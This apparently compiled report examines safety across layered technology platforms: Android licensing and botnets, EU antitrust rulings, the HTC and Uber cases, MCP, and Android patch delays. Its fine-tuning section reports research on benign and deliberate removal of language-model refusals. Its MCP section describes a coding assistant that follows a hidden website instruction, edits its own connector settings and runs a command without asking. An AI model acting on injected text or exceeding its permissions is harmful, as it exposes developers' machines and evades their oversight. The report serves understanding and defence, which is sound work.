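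Many of the devices already contained the malware when customers bought them. In other cases, the operators tricked people into installing infected apps, according to OODA Loop's *Google Sues Operators of 10-Million-Device Badbox 2.0 Botnet*. The Hacker News' *Google Sues 25 Chinese Entities* (2025) reports that the operators sold other criminals access to the victims' home networks. One group also made "evil twin" copies of apps from the Play Store to commit advertising fraud.

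Google could protect the devices that carried its services. It updated Play Protect, its malware scanner, to block apps associated with BADBOX, and its advertising team acted against the fraudulent traffic. On 11 July 2025 it also filed a complaint in New York against 25 entities in China under American computer fraud and racketeering laws, and asked for an order against the servers that controlled the botnet. Even if the lawsuit shut down every server, the malware would still be on the infected devices. Google had no means of sending them clean software and no licence to withdraw from their makers, and it couldn't stop another manufacturer from downloading the open-source code.

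Schneier (2025), in *Google Sues the Badbox Botnet Operators*, described the suit as a private company stepping into a void that governments had left. That seems fair, because a market regulator could order shops to stop selling an infected set-top box. Google could only refuse to license the box, which would have had little effect because its maker had never applied for a licence.

Google's own checks are better evidence for certification than the absence of certified devices from the botnet, because a maker that ships malware is unlikely to apply for certification. Since 2018, Google has scanned a device's system software for harmful programs when the maker wants to include Google's apps. It reported that the scan stopped 242 versions of such software in its first year. Because these makers wanted a licence, Google could insist that they remove the programs first.

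### The European case against anti-fragmentation agreements

In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for abusing its dominant position. It objected to the bundling of Search and Chrome, the exclusivity payments and the anti-fragmentation agreements, but not to Android's open-source model. In September 2022 the General Court upheld most of the decision. It annulled the part about payments that covered a manufacturer's whole range of devices, because the Commission had made errors in its analysis and had denied Google a proper hearing. This reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 2 July 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026).

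Amazon had developed a fork called Fire OS and needed manufacturers to build devices for it. Six of the largest refused, telling Amazon that building them would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Google argued that Fire OS had failed for other reasons. The General Court accepted that there might have been other reasons, but found that the agreements had still denied Amazon access to those manufacturers.

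Google's main defence was that incompatible versions of Android would multiply and threaten the platform's survival. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) explains why the General Court rejected this argument. The Commission objected to the agreements' compatibility rules only where they covered devices without Google's apps, and Google could protect its ecosystem without extending the rules to those devices. The General Court also pointed to Android's market power, which made it hard to believe that fragmentation had endangered the platform.

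Google answered that Android might have grown so fast because of the agreements, and that the court should have looked at open-source systems that did less to prevent fragmentation. The objection is reasonable, since Android's growth under the agreements can't show what would have happened without them. But EU law requires a dominant firm to justify conduct of this kind. The Court of Justice, which hears appeals only on points of law, declared this part of Google's appeal inadmissible because Google was disputing the facts.

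Google also argued that poor-quality forks would damage its reputation. The General Court replied that Google could use its trademark to reserve the Android name for compatible devices, and Google had offered no detailed evidence that this would fail. Google further objected to other firms profiting from its technology, but the court considered this a consequence of Google's own choice to publish the code.

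Neither court decided whether forks are less secure. The General Court expressly left open how much harm fragmentation does, and the Commission had said only that Google produced no credible evidence of technical failures in forks. Even if BADBOX 2.0 provided such evidence seven years later, the condition that Google lost would presumably not have applied to the makers of the unbranded set-top boxes, because anti-fragmentation agreements bound only manufacturers that wanted Google's apps.

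Google has kept most of the conditions that matter for safety. It can require encryption, verified start-up and a passed test suite on any device that carries its apps. In 2018 the Commission explicitly allowed a "reasonable, fair and objective system" for ensuring that such devices work correctly. Google can also refuse the Android name to incompatible devices, and the courts found no fault with the content of any particular compatibility rule. But it can't refuse its apps to a manufacturer because of what that manufacturer installs on its other products. In October 2018, while its first appeal was pending, Google began letting manufacturers sell incompatible phones and tablets in Europe alongside their licensed ones.

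When a dominant provider cites security as a reason to exclude a product, the risk must also be real. Google cited security and the lack of a suitable template when it refused to allow an electric-car charging app by the Italian energy company Enel on Android Auto, its software for car dashboards. Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million. Digital Watch's *Google loses European court battle over Android Auto access* reports that the Court of Justice backed the authority in 2025, holding that dominant companies must let other firms' products work with theirs unless there are valid security risks.

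### What comma.ai can refuse to altered versions

The licence for comma.ai's openpilot lets anyone change the software, including the safety code, which checks commands before they reach the car and blocks those outside set limits. The company tries to protect this code through a separate set of rules for forks. Developers must not disable or weaken the system that monitors the driver's attention, or the checks for excessive steering and acceleration. A developer who changes the safety code may not use the openpilot name, and must keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for the changes, and pass them all.

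Many forks are public, so comma.ai or anyone else can read the code and run the tests. A private fork is harder to find, although comma.ai may notice it if a device running it connects to the company's servers. The penalty is a ban from those servers for the fork's developer and its users. Because users are banned too, they have a reason to avoid careless developers. However, openpilot runs on the device in the car, so a banned user loses online services but can keep driving with the altered code. comma.ai may also lose the driving data that would have shown how the fork behaves.

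comma.ai's position is weaker than Google's because its servers are less important to a driver than the Play Store is to a phone maker. Its rules are nevertheless better aimed at safety in one respect: a developer who alters the critical code has to test the alteration.

### Usage policies and open-weight licences

Providers of hosted AI models set conditions through usage policies, which become part of the integrator's contract. The policies typically ban uses such as fraud, weapons development and the sexual exploitation of children. Some also include requirements for how integrators build their products. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, required firms that gave consumers legal or medical advice to have a qualified professional review the model's output first, and to disclose that they were using AI. The contracts also contain commercial conditions, such as bans on using a model's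 output to train a competing model.

A provider can detect some breaches by running automated classifiers over requests and answers. A stream of questions about making explosives, for example, will probably stand out. But the provider can't tell from the traffic whether a doctor read an answer before the patient did. To find that out, it would have to audit the integrator or wait for a complaint. It also may not know who the end users are. An outside group found the problem with FoloToy's teddy bear. If the provider suspends an integrator, the integrator's product immediately stops receiving answers.

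Meta tries to impose similar conditions through its licence for Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download. The licence incorporates a use policy that bans uses such as operating critical infrastructure or heavy machinery, and requires developers to tell users about known dangers of their systems. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission, which is a commercial condition. Meta can end the licence of an integrator that breaks the terms and require the integrator to delete the model.

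Meta can't see how people use Llama on their own computers, so it relies on reports. In 2024 Reuters found that researchers with links to China's military had used an early Llama model to build a tool for military intelligence, although Meta prohibited military use. The researchers had described the work in a published paper. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no technical way to take the model back. It could have sued, but a court order would have worked only if the researchers obeyed it. Google's terms for its earlier Gemma models reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google can't remotely restrict a copy on a computer that has no connection to it.

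Many other open-weight models have no such conditions. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba published Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, and neither licence limits what people may use a model for.

| Rule | How the provider can find a breach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Android compatibility | The maker's tests, then Google's check before it licenses its apps | No Play Store, Google apps or Android name |
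| openpilot's rules for forks | Reading public code; data from connected devices | Loss of the openpilot name; a ban from comma.ai's servers |
| Usage policy for a hosted model | Monitoring of traffic; complaints and outside tests | Suspension of access |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Reports and published evidence | End of the licence; a lawsuit if the user keeps the model |
| MIT or Apache licence for a model | No limits on use to enforce | None for how the model is used |

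If a dominant AI provider refused its hosted model to firms that also sold products built on unapproved open-weight models, it would risk the objection that defeated Google's anti-fragmentation agreements. It could still set safety rules for products that use its own model. Whether any AI provider is legally dominant depends on how a competition authority defines the market.

An open-weight provider could borrow more from Android by publishing a test suite for fine-tuned versions of its model and reserving its name for those that pass, as comma.ai partly does. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 instead requires anyone who fine-tunes the model and distributes the result to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. That requirement does not include any test of the altered safeguards.

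## How integration can remove a safeguard

A firm can take a safe platform, change something for an ordinary commercial reason, and sell a product whose protections no longer work. Phone makers, car developers and firms that build on AI models have all done this, usually without meaning to.

### Added code that bypasses a protection

HTC, a Taiwanese phone maker, added its own apps to Android to set its phones apart from competitors', and changed the software to suit American network operators. In 2013 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, charged HTC's American subsidiary with failing to secure these changes. According to *Device Squad* (2013), in which the agency explained the case to other businesses, this was its first case against a mobile device maker.

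Android asks for the user's consent before another company's app can use the microphone, see the phone's location or send text messages. HTC's voice recorder had permission to use the microphone, but it didn't check whether an app that asked it to record had permission too. A malicious app could therefore record the user through HTC's app. Security engineers call this permission re-delegation, and *Device Squad* compares it to a friend who gives the combination to your safe to anyone who asks. The FTC's *Complaint* (2013) put the number of affected phones at about 18.3 million. Another HTC app could install other apps without showing the user a permission screen. HTC gave users no way to remove either app.

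Network operators also contributed to the problem. Sprint and AT&T told HTC to install Carrier IQ, a program that collected data to diagnose network faults, on about 10.3 million Android phones. HTC wrote the code that connected Carrier IQ to the phone, and any app with internet access could exploit that connection to read incoming text messages. HTC also forgot to turn off a test setting, which copied the same information into a log that some other apps could read.

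HTC was in the best position to foresee these flaws and test for them. Google's guides for manufacturers described secure methods, and the FTC believed that a few lines of code would have closed the gap in the voice recorder. But the FTC alleged that HTC had not tested its phones for such flaws, had not trained its engineers adequately in security, and had no process for handling reports from outside researchers. Android's permission system worked as designed, so testing that system alone would probably have missed the problem.

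HTC settled without admitting the charges, so no court ruled on them. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2013) gave HTC 30 days to release patches, either directly or through network operators, for phones with operating system versions from December 2010 or later. HTC also had to set up a security programme and pay for an independent assessment every two years for 20 years. The order did not require HTC to find and correct flaws in other companies' software unless they resulted from HTC's own "integration, modification, or customization". This boundary is sensible because it makes the integrator responsible for its own changes but not for all of Android. When a member of the public asked for HTC to always supply the latest version of Android, the FTC (2013) replied that the case concerned flaws HTC had introduced.

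The order included no fine, but the FTC warned that later violations could cost HTC up to $16,000 each. Phone owners received no refunds. One had asked for refunds and compensation, but the FTC considered the patches and the security programme an appropriate remedy. Consumers separately sued Carrier IQ, HTC, Samsung and other manufacturers, but not Google, over the data collection. The defendants denied the claims, according to *Carrier iQ Consumer Privacy Litigation*, and settled for $9 million, which a court approved in 2016. Daniels (2016) reported in *Consumers Push For $9M Deal In HTC, Samsung Data Suit* that about 57,000 people could benefit, which is roughly $158 each before legal costs.

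### A protection switched off to avoid a conflict

Uber's self-driving division built its test cars from Volvo XC90s. Volvo had equipped the cars with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but both systems switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

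The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, found two reasons for switching off Volvo's systems. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each company's system was likely to misread signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to choose between commands from two systems. Volvo knew about the arrangement and had made it possible for Uber to build its cars this way.

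Uber's replacement was weaker. It limited braking to 7 m/s², though the car could reach about 9 m/s² on that road. When the software detected an emergency that called for harder braking than its limits allowed, it waited one second before acting, in case of a false alarm, and didn't alert the operator in the driver's seat during that time. If it then calculated that braking within its limits couldn't prevent the crash, it only slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert. Uber relied on the operator to brake hard and soften the impact, which Volvo's system would have done automatically.

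The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited for one second. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the crash. The car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit the woman.

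The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them removed a layer of protection.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own systems switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These favourable results came from the company that made the system, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph when the emergency began, the top speed for which Volvo's pedestrian function was designed. However, the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting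 it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Uber could have foreseen the danger. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained operators to watch for people crossing in the middle of the road. It could also have compared its emergency braking with Volvo's on a test track before switching Volvo's off. By December 2018, when testing resumed, Uber had resolved the conflict between the two systems by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

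Uber settled with the woman's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Further training that weakens refusals

Uber's engineers knew which protection they had switched off, but a firm that fine-tunes a language model can weaken the model's safeguards without realizing it. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is spread through the same numbers that training adjusts.

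In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data could weaken refusals, both in open-weight models and in models that developers accessed through an API. Other teams showed that people could deliberately remove Llama 2's safety training at low cost while keeping most of the model's abilities.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined accidental weakening in newer models. They used only harmless data to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests and had two other language models judge whether the answers complied. For most of the versions, the judges agreed in 98.7% of cases. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied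 with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The effect depended heavily on the training data. The main experiment covered seven of the models, each trained three times on each of five data sets:

| Training data | Versions with a rise of at least 10 points | Typical rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca: general instructions and answers | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly: general instructions and answers | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
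| Code-Alpaca: programming instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K: school maths problems | 3 of 21 | A few points at most, but 23 to 35 in one model |
| MedQA: medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. It complied with 34% to 59% after training on any of the three instruction sets, but with less than 2% after training on maths problems or medical questions. When the researchers retrained all of the model's parameters on instructions, instead of making a smaller adjustment, compliance rose as high as 84%. A version of Ministral 8B had the highest rate, 92%, though the original model had already complied with 24%.

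However, a firm can't safely assume that maths data are harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had held up in Cao and colleagues' experiment. The two teams probably differed in how they trained or tested the model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that safety results varied surprisingly even after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues also got different results when they repeated the same training with a different random starting point. The gap between repetitions was typically 5 points but reached 26. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe, even if the firm uses the same data.

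Cao and colleagues also tested whether the weakened models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly in every version. Just before the answer began, the separation had fallen to about 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The weakened models still contained the information, but less of it was present where the answer starts. This doesn't prove that the models use the information as the classifier does, but it fits the argument of *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism for turning recognition into refusal. That would also explain why developers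 can often restore refusals afterwards.

Some repairs and precautions already exist. *RefusalGuard* presents a training method that preserved much more of the models' safety while keeping competitive scores in maths. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that refusals held up better after fine-tuning when the original developer's safety training data were less similar to the fine-tuning data. A model developer can't know every integrator's data in advance, but it could test its safeguards against common kinds of fine-tuning data before release.

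Model developers have had good reason to foresee the problem since 2023, but Fraser and colleagues suspect that most well-intentioned integrators still don't know about it. A firm that fine-tunes a model can test for it by giving the original and altered models the same harmful requests. *SafeTune* (2026), which offers software for this, considers that firm best placed to measure and repair the damage. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that firms that download somebody else's fine-tuned model may reuse it without repeating the original safety training, and must decide, with incomplete information about how the supplier made it, whether to deploy, block or patch it. These firms would need to run the tests again themselves.

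There are few verifiable cases of a modified model causing harm, so it is hard to say who has been harmed by these failures. Cases may be few as much because injuries are difficult to trace to a particular modification as because they are rare.

### A flaw where components meet

In 2026 a dispute arose over software that no integrator had altered. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI models connect to outside tools and databases. Anthropic created it in late 2024 and donated it a year later to a foundation within the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted it.

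An application can use MCP to start a tool on the same computer by running a command. OX Security, a security company, reported that Anthropic's standard software passes the command along without checking it. If an application lets outside text influence that command, an attacker may be able to run their own program. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* says every developer building on MCP inherits this exposure by default. OX Security's research led to more than ten entries in the public register of software vulnerabilities, all rated high or critical. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026), the coding assistant Windsurf could pick up a hidden instruction from a website, change its own connector settings and run the resulting command without asking the developer.

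Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". LangChain and Microsoft took the same position about their products. OX says Anthropic considers it the application developer's job to check inputs, but VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on record. ARMO, another security company, rejected the claim that this is a flaw in the protocol. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, ARMO argues that starting a local tool this way is no more dangerous than installing an ordinary software package, and that developers should take the same precautions.

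ARMO has a point, since a connector that starts programs has to run commands, and only the application's developer knows which ones are legitimate. OX objects that if every developer must add the same check, some will forget. It estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, a rough figure, though the argument doesn't depend on the exact number. The standard software could refuse to run any program the developer hasn't listed, and let developers who need more turn this off. Developers would still decide what to allow, but forgetting to do so would no longer leave their applications open.

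HTC left out checks that Google had documented, whereas MCP's standard software, at least as OX describes it, included the unsafe behaviour by default. Both Anthropic and application developers could have foreseen the danger, because unchecked input that reaches a command is a familiar kind of security flaw. Each developer could have tested its own product, as OX eventually did for many of them. The makers of the individual products have had to make the repairs, and Patch Day Alert reported that some had not yet released a patch.

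### Which firms the rules should reach

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue that rules for the companies that train foundation models can fail if integrators are free to undo the required safeguards. Their proposals cover firms that modify somebody else's model, by fine-tuning it or building software around it that extends its capabilities, but not firms that use a model as supplied.

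Integrators can also increase the danger by making a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research by Tom Davidson and others on techniques such as teaching a model to use tools or having it choose the best of several answers. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The original developer's safety tests may therefore be out of date even if the model still refuses every request it was trained to refuse.

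Governments could put duties directly on integrators, such as registering, testing the altered model, adding safeguards or reporting incidents. A regulator could then step in when a particular modification was dangerous. The main objection is that such rules would cover too many firms. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. A regulator could not examine them all, small firms would bear the heaviest burden for their size, and there might not be enough experts to do the required safety work properly. Many integrators also lack the access or information needed to find the risks they had created.

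Alternatively, governments could require the original developers to guard against modifications. Developers could test how easily fine-tuning removes a safeguard, restrict or monitor fine-tuning on their own servers, check who their customers are, and leave a safety margin for likely changes. This would involve far fewer firms. But many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models, and no developer can anticipate every change. Developers might also ban useful modifications or monitor their customers too closely.

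The lightest approach would be to publish voluntary guidance and clarify when someone can sue over harm from a modified model. That would avoid burdening thousands of firms that cause no trouble. But firms could ignore the guidance, and an injured person would struggle to prove what a developer had done wrong.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance, putting duties concerning modifications into any law on the original developers, and watching for harm before regulating integrators. If regulation proves necessary, they would apply it only to firms that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly make significant changes to its safeguards or have other reasons to believe the risk has become unacceptable. These firms would have to register and show that they had not raised the risk too far or had dealt with it. The EU already recognises that a modified model can count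 as new, though its AI Office expects very few integrators to take on a model provider's duties this way.

This would keep the number of regulated firms manageable, but it could miss the accidental weakening that Cao and colleagues measured. A firm that trains a model on harmless customer-service conversations and never checks its refusals hasn't knowingly changed a safeguard. It would also have a reason not to check, since a bad result could bring it under the rules. Williams and colleagues suggest that original developers should provide or recommend tests for modified models, but only as voluntary guidance. A short compulsory test before release, supplied by the original developer and run by whoever fine-tuned the model, would close much of this gap without requiring a full safety case from every small firm. The test would have to be run on each new version because results vary so much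 between versions.

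## How a security fix reaches an Android phone

Google writes many of Android's security fixes but can't install them on most phones, because the phone makers have altered the system and control its updates. A fix therefore passes through several companies on its way to the user, and each can delay it. The FTC ordered HTC to repair its phones within 30 days, but for most of Android's history, ordinary fixes have had no such deadline.

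### From a private report to a public bulletin

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in how Android handles Bluetooth messages and reports it privately to Google. According to Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025), Google's security team confirms the flaw, judges its severity and gives it a CVE number, which identifies it in public vulnerability databases. Engineers then write and test a patch, and the time this takes varies widely.

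Google sends the finished patch to phone makers and chip makers in a private bulletin about 30 days before it lists the flaw in the public Android Security Bulletin. A patch that misses one private bulletin waits for the next. Until mid-2025 nearly all fixes followed this monthly cycle, and urgent ones still do.

The private notice exists because a published patch helps attackers. In its January 2026 bulletin, reposted by Geeks for your information (2026), Google promised to release the corrected source code within 48 hours. Anyone can then compare the old and new code to find the flaw, which remains on every phone without the update. Jones, Yen and colleagues noted in *Deploying Android Security Updates* (2020) that most exploits, the programs or techniques that use a flaw, appear within two weeks of publication.

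If the flaw is in the code for a processor or modem, the chip maker usually has to write the fix. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024) found that chip makers and phone makers took between 180 days and a year to resolve 95% of such flaws. Google can add to the delay. *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019) reported that Qualcomm and the Linux project, whose code Android uses, released some fixes well before Google passed them on. Many chip flaws never appear in Google's bulletins. The share that appeared there rose from 35% in 2019 to 59% in 2021, then fell to 25% in 2023.

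Most bulletins carry two dates, called security patch levels. The earlier one covers flaws that are similar on all Android devices, and the later one adds those in particular chips and in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Android Open Source Project (2026) says this lets phone makers fix the shared flaws sooner. But *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay et al., 2024) found that Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically used the earlier level. A phone's settings may therefore show the current month even though the phone lacks that month's chip fixes.

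The phone maker merges the patches into its own version of Android, tests the result and prepares a separate update for each model. Acar and colleagues estimate that Samsung, with 1,400 models sold in 97 countries and through 109 network operators, would need about 20,000 variations of every update. A network operator may then have to approve the update for phones sold under its brand. The phone maker or operator then releases the update in batches, so that any fault shows up on a few phones before it reaches them all. Finally, the user installs the update.

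### How long phones wait

Jones and colleagues measured most of this chain in the United States. They collected 1,953 update announcements from AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon between August 2015 and December 2019, covering 274 models from 25 phone makers. The median delay between a bulletin and the matching update announcement was 24 days, and it hardly changed over the four years. Phone makers had received the patches about a month before each bulletin, so they and the operators typically took nearly eight weeks in all.

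To see when updates reached users, the researchers examined 152 million anonymised requests that Android phones sent to a social network in 2019, which showed the software version each phone was running. The median phone changed version 11 days after its operator announced the update, and about 70% of phones had the update within two weeks. Users probably caused little of this delay. They opened the app only every six days on average, so an installed update could go unrecorded for days, and many were waiting for the update to reach their batch.

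The 24-day figure understates the wait for many fixes, because the average model received only 35% of the monthly updates. A fix from a skipped month arrives with a later update. Older models received fewer updates, and support dropped sharply at about three years, but the updates they did receive were no slower to arrive. The researchers found no sign that updates arrived faster when they fixed severe flaws, although they had expected this.

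Relations between particular companies mattered more. Motorola phones received updates after a median of 10 days on T-Mobile and 37 on AT&T. Among Samsung's popular Galaxy models, phones tied to an operator received updates four days sooner on average than unlocked ones. Jones and colleagues conclude that business decisions can outweigh technical difficulties.

Acar and colleagues studied a longer period and more countries. They gathered 367,000 official update records from 2014 to 2023 for phones, tablets and watches from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google. The paper counts 599 devices, although its figures for the four makers add up to 590. For each update, the researchers calculated how long after Google's patch date the maker had its software ready:

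| Maker | Update records | Average delay | Average number of updates | Average time from first to last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 354,165 | 140 days | 16.5 | 757 days |
| Oppo | 9,241 | 35 days | 8 | 583 days |
| Xiaomi | 2,286 | 32 days | 3 | 170 days |
| Google | 900 | None | One a month | About three years |

Samsung's average is misleading because a minority of devices, with delays of up to several years, pulled it up. Of the 256 devices in the calculation, 211 had an average delay under 70 days. The longest delays were for patch levels from 2016 to early 2018. The low totals for Xiaomi and Oppo may be partly due to missing records, since both companies have changed where they announce updates. Xiaomi's delay fell from 163 days in December 2018 to 25 in 2023.

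Google has a perfect record, but it had a much easier job, with 10 supported devices to Samsung's 158 when the researchers wrote. One of the paper's authors works at Google, which also helped fund the research, but the records are public and the team released its data and code.

Earlier studies had mostly blamed fragmentation, the large number of different phones and Android versions. Acar and colleagues also point to phone makers' decisions, above all how often they choose to update a device. Samsung usually starts its better phones on monthly updates and later moves them to quarterly and then twice-yearly ones. The average delay was 25 days for phones on the monthly list, 42 on the quarterly and 62 on the twice-yearly. Phones on the twice-yearly list typically received an update every 91 days. Since bulletins were monthly, a fix that had just missed one update would take about 91 + 62 −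 30 = 123 days, or four months, to become available.

The number and speed of updates also varied by country. Samsung phones on the monthly list typically received 39 updates in Luxembourg, with a delay of 21 days, but 15 in Jamaica, with a delay of 52 days. All five countries with the fewest updates were in Latin America and the Caribbean. The researchers could not find out why, because Samsung doesn't explain these differences.

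They found that network operators had little effect. Samsung phones tied to an operator waited 29 days for a fix during monthly support, compared with 26 days for those that weren't. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jones and colleagues, who compared individual operators, because an average over 109 operators can hide differences between fast and slow ones.

*Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* (Deng, Acar and colleagues, 2026), a successor study, extends the records to 567,000, covering 904 devices from six makers in 98 countries between 2014 and 2024. It again finds notable differences between makers, device types and regions, and attributes delays to problems at particular makers as well as to fragmentation.

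### Supported phones that received no updates

A phone could be on its maker's support list and still not receive updates. Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold3 5G was listed for monthly updates when Acar and colleagues checked, yet four American versions had received none for almost ten months. The researchers matched published flaws to the phone's Android version and chip, and found 142 that the missing updates should have fixed. Six were critical flaws that attackers could exploit remotely without the user doing anything.

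In February 2021 Samsung promised at least four years of security updates for 85 devices. The researchers found 8,033 combinations of model and country or operator for these devices, and 343 of them, about 4%, had received no update in the past year. One version of the Galaxy A7 stopped receiving updates 1,272 days before Samsung removed the phone from its list. Oppo kept its Reno4 on the quarterly list although some versions had received no updates since 2020.

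The researchers relied on what the makers published, so some of these gaps could be missing announcements rather than missing updates. But buyers have only the same announcements to go by. Samsung's lists name phones by model, such as the Galaxy S20 FE, even though the last recorded updates for that phone's Hungarian and Bulgarian versions were more than two years apart.

Once updates stop, known flaws accumulate. Acar and colleagues estimate that a phone has 382 after two years, about 50 of them critical. The estimate probably includes some flaws that an attacker could not use on a particular phone. But exploiting about 89% of the flaws required no action by the user, and Deng and colleagues found almost the same share in their larger set of records.

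### What Google can update without the phone maker

Google has reduced its dependence on phone makers in three ways. The oldest is Google Play services, a background app that Google introduced in 2012. It supplies many of Google's proprietary APIs, such as those for sign-in and location, and includes Play Protect. Google updates it directly on phones licensed to carry Google's apps, including many whose makers stopped supporting them years ago. Google also uses the Play Store to update WebView, the component that apps use to display web pages. Play services may block an app that exploits a flaw in the kernel, but it can't repair the operating system itself, so the flaw remains. Neither Jones nor Acar and their colleagues measured how much sooner fixes arrive this way, because they tracked updates to the phone's system software.

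Before Project Treble arrived with Android 8 in 2017, a phone maker had to adapt every Android update to the chip in each model, often with the chip maker's help. Treble put a stable interface between the Android system and the code for the hardware (*Data Security on Mobile Devices*, 2021), so a phone maker can replace the system without changing that code. The phone maker must still build, test and release the update, and the chip maker must still fix any flaw in the chip's code.

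Jones and colleagues found that updates took an average of 19 days for models with Treble and 26 for those without. Treble models were newer, but age is unlikely to explain the gap because it had almost no effect on delay in the same data. The two groups probably also differed in price, popularity and maker, so the comparison doesn't establish that Treble caused the difference. The researchers also found that Treble phones changed software version more often in 2019, but this evidence is weaker because Google's own phones change their version number with every security update, while Samsung's often don't.

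Google can deliver some fixes without the phone maker through Project Mainline, which it introduced in Android 10 in 2019. Mainline divides parts of the system into modules that Google can replace much as it updates an app. There were 25 modules when Acar and colleagues wrote, including software for playing media and connecting to Wi-Fi. Google can't use Mainline to fix other parts of the system, including the kernel, the code for a chip and anything the phone maker has added.

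Jones and colleagues studied Mainline too early to judge it. Only 11% of the active phones in their data supported it, 87% of those were Google's Pixels, and their method couldn't detect its updates. According to *Android Security Patch Levels*, a running summary of Android's security bulletins, Google could deliver 17 of the 215 fixes in November 2026 through Mainline, and 3 of the 25 in October. The November fixes included one for a critical flaw that let attackers run their own code remotely. Mainline is an important exception to the usual wait, but phone makers still had to deliver more than nine in ten of November's fixes.

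### Fewer full bulletins and source-code releases

The July 2025 Android security bulletin was the first of 120 to list no vulnerabilities. Google had stopped sending out every finished fix each month. Android Enterprise Community's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025) explains that full bulletins now appear in March, June, September and December, while those in other months cover only urgent flaws, such as ones attackers are already exploiting. Urgency is separate from the formal severity rating, so a "critical" flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting can wait for the quarterly bulletin. The September 2025 quarterly bulletin listed 119 flaws.

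The case for the change is that phone makers may find it easier to manage. In 2018, Google called monthly updates the best practice and updates every 90 days the minimum (Android Developers Blog (2018)), but many makers never offered monthly updates for their cheaper phones. With fewer patches to merge in most months, they may send out urgent ones sooner and at least keep to a quarterly schedule. A maker may also install an ordinary fix before the bulletin lists it. For example, Samsung sent out several patches in February 2026, when Google's bulletin listed none, heise online's *Patchday Android* reported.

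The main criticism comes from GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for privacy and security, and concerns how early phone makers receive patches. They used to receive them one month before publication, and now receive many of them several months before. Android Authority points out that tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies can see the private bulletins, so details might leak to attackers long before most phones have the fix. It calls the risk hypothetical, but the amount of exposed material is considerable. On 30 November 2026, GrapheneOS offered a preview release containing Android 17 patches from the bulletins for December 2026 through May 2027 (Releasebot's *GrapheneOS Release Notes* (2026)).

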